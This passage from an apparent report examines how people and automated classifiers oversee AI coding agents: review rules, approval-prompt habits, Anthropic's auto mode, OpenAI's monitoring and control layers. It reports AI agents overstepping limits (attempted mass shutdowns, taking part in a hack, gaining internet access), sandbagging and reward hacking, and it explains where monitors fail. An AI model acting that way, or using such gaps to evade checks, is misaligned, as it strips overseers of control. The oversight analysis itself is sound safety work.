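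The figure is also old for such a fast-changing practice. In a separate analysis of public projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. A norm of checking agents' work may have spread, or more projects with strict rules may have begun to use agents.

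Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' work over time and commented on less of it. Both trends could be real, because more pull requests may get a human review while the average review becomes less thorough. A count of reviews would not detect that loss of thoroughness.

### Senior sign-off

Some companies might respond to faults in AI-assisted work by requiring a senior engineer to approve it. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon was about to do this after a series of outages on its shopping site. According to a summary of the report in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

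In a public statement, Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It confirmed that a weekly operations meeting had reviewed several outages, one of which involved an AI tool. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that none of the outages involved AI-written code, that its systems had let one team's error spread too far, and that it had updated its internal guidance.

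Press accounts of internal documents suggest more concern than the statement does. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Treadwell also reportedly acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. The *Financial Times* compared two versions of a document for the meeting and found that the later one no longer referred to "GenAI-assisted changes". Amazon is not a confirmed example of a sign-off rule, because it may have considered one and dropped it, or reporters may have misunderstood a narrower plan.

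If Amazon's account is right, the one outage that involved AI happened because a person acted on an AI tool's bad advice, so a rule that covered only AI-written code would have missed it.

Sign-off could still teach juniors a lot if seniors explain their objections, much as seniors did in the bank's co-construction groups, but that takes time. Suppose a senior engineer can read 400 lines an hour and has four juniors, who each submit five changes of 200 lines a week. Reading everything takes 10 hours a week. If the juniors' output grows as much as Meta's figures imply, it takes 31. A senior with other work to do will have to skim. The juniors will notice how quickly approvals arrive and may conclude that their code doesn't have to be correct to pass.

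A rule that applies only to juniors' AI-assisted work gives them another reason to hide that they used AI. Because it exempts seniors, juniors may come to see checking as something they can stop doing once they are promoted.

### A person answerable for every contribution

Anyone can send a change to an open-source project. Several projects now require a named person to answer for each contribution, whatever tool produced it. LLVM, a project that makes compilers (programs that turn source code into instructions a computer can run), lets contributors use any tool they like, but they must read and review all AI-generated code before asking another member to look at it. The contributor is "fully accountable" for the change and should be able to answer questions about it. LLVM also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval.

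LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the note that introduced the policy, attributes it to a growing number of nuisance contributions made with AI that the project received during 2025. A contributor can now generate a large change in minutes, and a maintainer (one of the people who look after the project) can then spend hours finding out that it doesn't work. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the contribution is worth to the project.

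The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a similar rule. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they may legally submit the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding that line and says the human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. The text followed a consensus at the project's 2025 Maintainers Summit, according to the proposal sent to its mailing list that December. However, It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that the original promise was only to put something in writing, with no commitment to enforce it.

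Under both rules, the author must read the code before the maintainers review it. A developer who reads an agent's code and merges it without a maintainer's review therefore meets only the first of LLVM's two requirements.

Requiring contributors to answer questions about their code, as LLVM does, is a better test of whether they read it than requiring a signature. A maintainer can ask why a function sorts the same list twice and see whether the contributor knows. The contributor could paste the question into a chatbot, but LLVM's policy discourages this because it "doesn't help anyone grow".

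LLVM also protects newcomers' chances to learn. It reserves small, non-urgent tasks, labelled "good first issue", for people learning the code, and forbids anyone to use AI to fix them. It expects new contributors to start with small changes they fully understand, so they practise writing and defending code before they have to judge an agent's. The *Nature Medicine* article proposed the same order for medical students.

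Newcomers can also see how the project treats people who ignore the rule. A maintainer who thinks a pull request breaks the rule posts a standard reply with a link to the policy, and moderators can lock the discussion if the contributor doesn't improve the change. If maintainers do post these replies, the written rule becomes a visible injunctive norm. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects rarely had any guidance on using AI agents, so most newcomers to open source won't find a policy or replies like these.

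Companies would first have to agree on who is answerable. Respondents to the LeadDev survey considered a case in which one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. About 48% held the person who requested the change accountable for how it behaves, and 14% the person who approved it.

### Automated checks in place of reading

Other developers want to stop reading most code and test what it does instead. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) describes following a self-imposed rule: "I will not read a line of this code." Martin writes the requirements, has agents write both the program and its tests, gets different AI models to review the result, and then tries the finished program as a user would. For a service that reports live American football scores, the checks would include whether the scores match the games, whether answers arrive within a fifth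 of a second and whether any passwords leak.

Such tests cover only the failures somebody thought of. The checks in Martin's example would not reveal that the program keeps every request forever and will run out of storage in March, unless one of the automated rules or AI reviewers happened to look for it. Martin acknowledges that a program can pass the tests and still need fixing.

Meta uses a more cautious version, which combines automated tests with AI review and keeps human readers for riskier changes. For most AI-generated changes, its RADAR system works in three stages:

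1. Fixed rules send sensitive code, such as code that comes under financial reporting law, to a human reviewer.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause a failure in a live service. Depending on the source of the change and the part of the company, only the safest 20% or 50% may continue.
3. A language model reads the code. It can approve the change only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

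A change that fails at any stage goes to a person. One that passes every stage merges after a fixed period, during which a person can still reject it. Meta also keeps records on each set of standing instructions it gives its coding agent. A set qualifies for automatic merging only after 60 days with no serious failures and few reverts (changes that engineers later undid).

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The system also handles some human-written code, under stricter limits. A person reviews every change interns write during their first 60 days at Meta, after which their changes can qualify for RADAR.

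Newcomers could learn less from automatic approval than from a colleague's questions. When a test fails, they know at once that something is wrong, but when it passes, they don't learn what an experienced engineer would have worried about. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of shared knowledge acceptable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they warn that this may change as RADAR takes on more.

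The rules behind the automation could fill part of the gap if newcomers read them. *Review is the bottleneck now* explains that the software company Rewind had a person examine each code repository and list the parts that AI may never approve. It gives the example of a 12-line database update that could lock a table of 50 million rows and bring the service down, while 3,000 lines of automatically regenerated code may carry almost no risk. A newcomer who studied the list would learn what the team is afraid of much faster than from individual reviews.

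### Whether people should still read every change

The first argument against having people read every change is the time it would take. Spending five minutes on each of the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged would have taken one person about 27,600 hours, or 15 years of full-time work. Martin also doubts that human review was ever as good as people remember, and says much of it concerned style and developers' egos. AI reviewers don't get tired, and a team can run them as many times as it will pay for.

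People who want reviewers to keep reading AI-written code argue that it often looks clean and professional even when it is wrong, so it can pass a superficial check. They add that a test can show that a payment system works without helping anyone repair it, so a team still needs people who understand its code when something breaks at night.

The evidence on defects is inconclusive. Engineers reverted changes reviewed by RADAR a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused serious failures one-fiftieth as often. But RADAR picks changes because they look safe, which could explain much of the difference. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the 10% of changes that the statistical model ranks as riskiest include 60% of those that cause serious failures. The other 90% would then cause such failures less than a thirteenth as often per change as the riskiest 10%, whoever reviewed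 them. A footnote seems to add that experts who examined the failures did not think a human reviewer would have caught them. This is more relevant, but it is still a judgment made in hindsight by a company assessing its own system.

Figures on the other side have similar problems. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites data from the company Faros showing that the ratio of incidents to pull requests rose by 243%, while the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31%. Osmani finds the second figure the hardest to dismiss because nobody decided to stop reviewing. Reviewers fell behind, teams began merging code unread, "and that became normal". This resembles the drift that Vaughan described at NASA. But unreviewed merges may not have caused the extra incidents, since teams were also producing more and larger changes. Osmani notes that Faros and CodeRabbit both sell to this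 market.

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) says that AI-written code had 1.7 times as many problems as human-written code in hundreds of open-source pull requests. Even if that is right, it supports more checking, but not necessarily by people. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that the company ships most of its low-risk changes without human review. It tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and sends changes to a human reviewer if the engineer has shipped risky work without asking for a review.

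Many people in the dispute take a middle position. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026), Osmani wants code authors to supply evidence that a change works, so that reviewers can concentrate on its risks and purpose. Houck would keep human attention for changes that need judgment. The weakness of such a policy is that reviewers may not know which changes those are, and newcomers are likely to know least. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny.

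A company could address both problems by having a newcomer and a senior engineer read a small random sample of the changes its automated system has approved, together and before the changes are merged. The faults they found would show what the system misses in changes it approves, which Meta's comparison can't show. The newcomer would also hear what an experienced reviewer asks about code that has already passed every test.

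## How staff at Anthropic came to hand more work to Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, asked its engineers and researchers how they decide how much work to give an AI agent and how closely to watch it. It published the results that December in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Many staff said they had gradually come to trust Claude with harder tasks, mostly because of their own experience with it. The study did not measure how much they had learned from one another.

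### Who took part

Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and ran an automated analysis of 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. About half of the survey responses came from people who answered a post in the company's internal chat. For the rest, Anthropic messaged 207 people in 20 teams, and 64 replied. It interviewed the first 53 people who responded. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude, good or bad, were probably more likely to take part.

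Respondents also had reasons to answer positively. They work for the company that sells Claude, and the first question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks for their name.

On average, Anthropic staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. These figures depend on memory and on answer options that mostly spanned 20 percentage points. An earlier study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI helped them with code they knew well. METR (2026) later concluded that another Anthropic staff survey, which the company had used in a risk report, provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing, among other problems, the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

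The transcripts don't depend on anybody's memory. But they cover only Claude Code, and they are internal, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

### Longer runs and fewer instructions

Between February and August 2025, staff gave Claude Code harder tasks and interrupted it less:

| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
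| Messages from the human | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Estimated difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Building new features rose from 14% to 37% of use, and design or planning rose from 1% to 10%.

More than half of the survey respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude. The survey did not define the phrase, so some people may have taken it to mean that nobody checks the result, and others that a quick look is enough. Many explained that they worked closely with Claude and checked its output, especially on complex or high-stakes tasks.

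These findings are compatible, because an engineer can let Claude take 21 steps and then read everything it changed. The transcripts record what people typed but not what they read, so they cannot show whether people checked less as they gave fewer instructions. They do suggest that more of the checking now happens at the end of a long run, when there is more to read and Claude may have built 15 steps on a mistake it made in step six.

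Greater trust is only one possible reason for the longer runs. Claude improved over those six months. Claude Code also launched in February 2025, according to the technology news site The Decoder, so the earlier transcripts come from people who were still getting used to a new tool. The August transcripts may also cover different people and tasks, and any change in which actions needed a person's approval would have affected the count.

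### Choosing what to hand over

Staff tended to give Claude tasks whose results they could check quickly, or "sniff-check", as one put it. They also handed over boring work, self-contained pieces of a larger project, and code they would soon throw away. Several used Claude for simple tasks in areas they knew little about. One didn't use it for anything that would take less than ten minutes. Most kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation, though many said this boundary moved as the models improved.

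The preference for work that is easy to check makes sense as a matter of time:

time with Claude = instructing it + checking the result + (chance of failure × time to do the task by hand)

Suppose a task takes an engineer an hour by hand, instructing Claude takes five minutes, and Claude fails one time in five. If checking takes 10 minutes, the task takes an average of 27 minutes with Claude (5 + 10 + 0.2 × 60). If checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 67 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

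If a better model fails only one time in 20, the first task takes 18 minutes and the second takes 58. Even with a model that never failed, the second would take 55 minutes if the engineer kept checking as before, but only five without the check. Better models therefore save little time on work that is hard to verify unless people check less or find a faster way to check, such as a good set of automated tests. An engineer who starts to delegate such work has a strong incentive to check less, whether or not the model is reliable enough to justify it.

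### The trust progression

Many interviewees said they started by giving Claude simple tasks and gradually delegated more complex ones, a pattern Anthropic calls a trust progression. One began by asking basic questions about the programming language Rust and now uses Claude Code for all coding.

Another engineer compared the process to learning to rely on Google Maps. At first they used the app only for routes they didn't know, then for routes where just the last mile was unfamiliar, and finally for their daily commute. By then they took whatever detour it suggested, assuming it had "considered all options". With Claude, the engineer began by asking for code in SQL, a database language they didn't know, but not in Python, which they did.

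So this engineer's first evidence about Claude came from work they couldn't judge well. Somebody who doesn't know SQL can see whether a query runs and whether the answer looks plausible, but may not notice that it counts some customers twice. Other staff preferred to use Claude for work they knew well, where they could follow everything it did, and they probably learned more about its faults from each task. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem.

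People who start with tasks that are easy to check can be fairly sure that Claude did them well, but Claude's record on them doesn't tell people much about tasks where errors are hard to see. If they move on to those and notice no more errors than before, Claude may be just as reliable there, or they may be missing its mistakes.

Staff members' growing trust in Claude may have been justified, since newer models could do more. But Anthropic could not tell from the study, which did not measure how often the work that staff accepted turned out to be wrong.

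### What staff learned from colleagues

None of the survey's 24 questions was about whether colleagues influenced how people use or check Claude. The interviews covered collaboration, but Anthropic reports no findings on whether anyone copied a colleague's habits. The trust progression is therefore based on individual accounts. An engineer who started using Claude Code for everything in the same month as the rest of the team might remember only that the tool kept working.

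A few remarks suggest that colleagues had some influence on how staff used Claude. One interviewee disliked that "have you asked Claude?" had become a common response. A newcomer who hears it learns that colleagues approve of asking Claude (an injunctive norm), but not how thoroughly they expect people to check its answers. Another engineer, who normally works on the parts of a program that users don't see, built a complex user interface with Claude. When the designers were surprised, the engineer told them that Claude had done it. In a workplace where people lose their colleagues' trust by admitting they use AI, the designers might never have heard this. They learned that Claude can build a good interface, but not how much correction its work needed.

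Working for an AI developer doesn't make everyone switch to a new tool at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) says that ChatGPT remained the default AI tool for work at the company for the first few months after it publicly released Codex, its coding agent. Staff may have been waiting for their colleagues to switch, as in Granovetter's threshold model, or each may have waited until Codex suited their own work.

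Anthropic has some of the data it would need to study how colleagues influence each other. The survey recorded each person's team and start date, but the 64 people who answered direct messages averaged only about three per team contacted. The transcripts are more promising, because the company could follow people who change teams and see whether the length of the runs they allow Claude moves towards the new team's average. It would have to compare similar tasks, because teams use Claude for different things. Building new features made up 55% of use in the team that does the first stage of training Claude, while understanding code made up 49% in the security team. Even then, the company would learn only how people steer Claude, and would still need to find out what they check.

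### Questions that once went to colleagues

Staff had started asking Claude first about many things they used to ask one another. One person estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude, and another that Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%. A senior engineer was sad that junior people came with questions less often, but added that they got better answers and learned faster.

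The change may be smaller than these percentages suggest. The person who sent 80–90% of questions to Claude also asked far more questions than before. If someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks 50, with 85% going to Claude, colleagues still get seven or eight. About half of the interviewees said their collaboration with colleagues hadn't changed.

OpenAI has evidence of a similar shift that doesn't depend on staff's impressions. *Research acceleration*, its September 2026 report, says that posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help fell during the year, and that as far as the company knew, people had not taken their questions to another channel run by humans. Attendance also fell at several teams' sessions for helping researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI links this to its agents, which staff say are very good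 at such troubleshooting. The decline therefore mostly concerns troubleshooting questions, and a quick answer from an agent may be a better use of everybody's time.

When a junior asks a senior why some code fails, the junior may also learn how the senior looks for the fault and which explanations the senior doubts. The senior finds out what the junior doesn't know, and may hear that Claude wrote the code and nobody has tested it. Both miss this if the junior asks Claude instead. If Claude also wrote the code, the junior is asking it to explain a mistake it may have made itself.

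Fewer conversations would also slow the spread of bad habits, because juniors would have fewer chances to copy careless seniors. The questions people still ask colleagues tend to be complex, and one of these may teach more than a dozen questions about settings. Neither company has reported whether juniors get worse at checking AI output when they ask colleagues fewer questions.

### Supervising with skills that may fade

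Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills if they rely on it too much. Several interviewees worried about this. Someone who tracks down a hard bug by hand learns how the system works, partly by reading code and documentation that turn out to be irrelevant to the bug. They may miss this learning if Claude takes them straight to the fault. One interviewee worried less about being unable to write code alone than about being unable to use AI safely for tasks that matter.

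Other staff thought they had lost no skills, or none that mattered. One said that using Claude still required careful thought and had sped up learning in some areas by making ideas quicker to test. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. A third admitted to getting worse at software engineering but thought the skills would come back if needed, and said "I just don't need them anymore". One engineer rejected the idea of getting rusty because it rests on the assumption that coding will some day go back to how it was.

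The study did not test anyone's skills, so it does not show who was right. Doctors' results after working with AI are also mixed. The engineer who said they no longer needed the old skills may be right about writing code but still need those skills to notice when Claude's code is wrong. But people who delegate a lot may get more practice at reviewing. One interviewee's work had shifted by at least 70% from writing new code to reviewing and revising it. It is not known whether reviewing alone keeps a person good at finding faults.

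Senior staff who learned to code without AI are in a safer position than newcomers. One senior engineer mostly used Claude when they already knew what a right answer should look like, and thought someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to avoid "blindly accepting the model output". To stay in practice, some engineers sometimes do tasks by hand that they know Claude could do. This is a good habit for junior engineers to copy, but colleagues can't tell from the finished code that its author chose to work without Claude.

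### Working habits in 2026

The models that Anthropic's staff described in August 2025 are now several generations old. The Decoder reports that by the second quarter of 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's production codebase, and that engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck.

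In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the company listed about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. The grading model found no kind of work that Claude did fully autonomously.

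The 26% and the survey's 0–20% measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show a change over time. Individuals in the survey reported what they could delegate, while the index estimates what Claude does across the company, and a Claude model might misjudge its own share. But both figures suggest that staff still supervised most of what Claude did, even as it did more of the work.

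OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November follow-up, estimates how often the company's agents complete researchers' tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that between August and mid-October the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Agents completed some of the remaining tasks with a person's help. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

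OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could raise the overall success rate substantially even if the agents didn't improve. If agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks, and monitoring grows from a fifth of the work to three-fifths, with coding making up the rest, the overall rate rises from 36% to 57%. But learning to give agents the tasks they do well is itself a gain in calibrated reliance. Researchers could learn this from their own failures or from colleagues' warnings, and the published figures don't separate the two.

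For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Work that is hard to verify was therefore probably under-represented, although misplaced trust would do the most damage there. According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

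A mistake in AI output can also spread to work that depends on it. OpenAI published a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on it. It also revised 14 others.

Researchers now have a lot of agent output to check. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. A researcher who spent four hours a day checking would have about five minutes for each hour of agent work. Some of that work doesn't need to be read, since an agent may spend hours watching a training run in which nothing happens. But researchers can no longer follow their agents step by step, as many of Anthropic's staff still did in 2025, so they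 have to choose which results to look at.

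## Approval prompts, monitoring and review rules inside AI companies

Most checking of AI output leaves no record, but permission prompts are an exception. Before a coding agent runs a command or changes a file, it can show the user the proposed action and wait for a yes or no. The agent's supplier can count the answers from customers and its own staff. The count shows what people decided, but not whether they read the request first.

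### Supervision by new and experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code at that time asked for permission before it acted. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which turns the prompts off, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

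Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is one stretch of work between an instruction and Claude's next stop. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving actions one by one to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but four more interruptions per 100 turns don't show that experienced users catch as many errors as newcomers. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so the newcomers' 5% interruption rate leaves out much of their supervision. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions also have little to do with checking. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened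 because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The rise in auto-approval also has more than one possible explanation. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody's habits changed. Those who stayed may have learned from their own experience or from colleagues. Anthropic did not examine who worked with whom.

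Anthropic reports that, among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because they had less to correct. However, a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded, so the study doesn't show whether staff missed errors that the model also missed.

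### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks the 97% rate suggests that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether developers read the commands they approve. Suppose two developers each see 1,000 prompts, five of them for commands that would do damage, and both approve 97%. One reads every command and refuses those five, along with 25 harmless ones because she prefers another approach. The other reads none of them, approves all five, and refuses 30 harmless ones because he has changed his mind about the task.

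An automated reviewer at OpenAI approves even more requests, about 99% of those it reviews. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, a restricted area in which it can work freely. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex then finds a safer route in four cases and asks the user in three. A program doesn't get tired of prompts, so the high approval rate presumably means that most requests are harmless or that the reviewer's instructions are lenient.

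Other figures do make reflexive clicking likely. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to push back when they have something substantial to read, though they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different one. By June 2026, 62% of users had either switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 97% excludes every action for which no prompt appeared. One click on "don't ask again" can replace hundreds of later decisions, and a colleague watching the user work will then see commands run without anyone approving them.

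Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts.

These testers had no project to lose, so they may have been less careful than engineers at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Still, it suggests that a run of harmless prompts can produce a habit of approving within a single session. If so, a whole team could become careless without anyone copying a colleague.

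### How a default sets a norm

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. An automated classifier now reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, a quick filter flags suspicious actions and a slower step then examines only those. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

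The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the commands planted for the testers, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have caught 943. People who approve prompts as these testers did would therefore be much better protected with the classifier, and would lose almost no protection by giving up manual approval.

The classifier compares less favourably with a careful person. Anthropic also tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what staff wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as approved, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. The 52 cases include only actions that a person or a later check had noticed. Anthropic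 called the switch to the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A default setting is an institutional rule that affects even people who work alone. Under the old default, newcomers had to approve or reject each command and could reasonably assume that careful people read the commands first. Under the new default, they may rarely see a prompt. They can infer that the supplier considers this acceptable (an injunctive norm) and that most people work this way (a descriptive norm). Anyone who wants to approve each action now has to change a setting, and may have to explain to colleagues why their work takes longer.

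Employers can also set the default. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, switched all 550 of its employees to auto mode. At such a company, new employees form their first habits from the default setting, before they have seen how their colleagues work.

The change also makes later figures harder to interpret. When people had to turn the prompts off themselves, doing so was a sign of trust or impatience. Now that the prompts are off by default, a high share of sessions without manual approval may only mean that people haven't changed their settings.

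Staff at the AI companies work under similar arrangements. Auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic, where it once stopped Claude from shutting down programs across about 2,000 machine environments and deleting training jobs that were running on hundreds of chips. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that most staff use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text processed, ran with automated review. But the figures on habitual approval come from other people:

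| Finding | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|
| Full auto-approval in about 20% of new users' sessions and over 40% of experienced users' | Claude Code users in general |
| 97% of prompts approved and 39% of plans rejected | Claude Code users in general |
| 13.6% of planted dangerous commands refused | Paid testers |
| Interventions per session down from 5.4 to 3.3 | Anthropic's staff |
| 17% of 52 unwanted actions missed by the classifier | Sessions run by Anthropic's staff |
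| Most Codex desktop use under automated review | OpenAI's staff |

None of these figures gives the share of prompts that staff at either company approved, or how many dangerous ones they caught.

### OpenAI's rules for its own models

Approving actions one at a time works less well when an agent runs for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something the user would not have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the entire run. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model continues.

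OpenAI's monitoring has changed quickly. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that in March the company reviewed staff members' sessions with coding agents only after they had ended and passed suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes four automated layers. Probes look for warning signs in a model's internal signals, a second model reviews the first model's actions, an investigative agent looks further, and an automated investigation follows. People respond to the cases that remain. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and reinforcement learning (training by reward) run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

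OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets rules for research, staff use and release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

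Some of these rules work regardless of staff habits. A model with no internet connection stays offline even if everyone on the team has stopped reading its output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

Other rules lead to a human decision, which habit can also affect. The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody decides to stop the job, so they don't include the time people take to notice a problem and agree that it is serious. When the monitor pauses a session, the user faces another permission prompt, with more at stake. If the last ten alarms were false, the user may click "continue" as readily as the testers approved the planted command. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less.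 This could keep people attentive if the adjustment removes false alarms and not real ones.

Like those who provide effective challenge in banks, people who review a model before wider use need enough influence to hold it back when colleagues are waiting for it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document safety in a structured way before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Written arguments give reviewers specific claims to dispute, but people can also start approving them by habit, especially if an AI drafts them.

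### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI accepted further commitments, which are voluntary, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

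The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since agreed to, and names SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

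The auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the audit could then take a month or two years. The dated commitments also don't cover how carefully staff check what AI systems produce. An auditor who only confirmed that a company had a review procedure would not find out whether reviewers read what they approved.

Because the six companies are adopting these structures at a government's request, their daily work may diverge from them, as Meyer and Rowan warned. But an internal safety team has a reason to keep asking about a rule after the announcement, and its members can object to a colleague's shortcut as part of their job.

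### The argument for concern

Put together with what happens in other professions, these facts suggest an argument for worrying about the culture of oversight inside AI companies:

1. Staff supervise more AI output than they can read.
2. Habits of checking spread among them, as in other professions.
3. Some of the output they supervise is itself safety testing.
4. A lax checking norm could therefore weaken several safeguards at once.

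#### More output than people can read

OpenAI's researchers each run dozens of hours of agent work a day. Outside investigators have also had trouble reviewing this much material. METR examined an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents took part in a hack involving the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse them and said it had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents".

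People don't need to read everything if automated checks pick out the right parts. Hall and Thompson tested how well AI auditors do this on transcripts that people had already labelled. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent transcripts, the best of them caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating on a task) and about 80% of sandbagging (hiding an ability).

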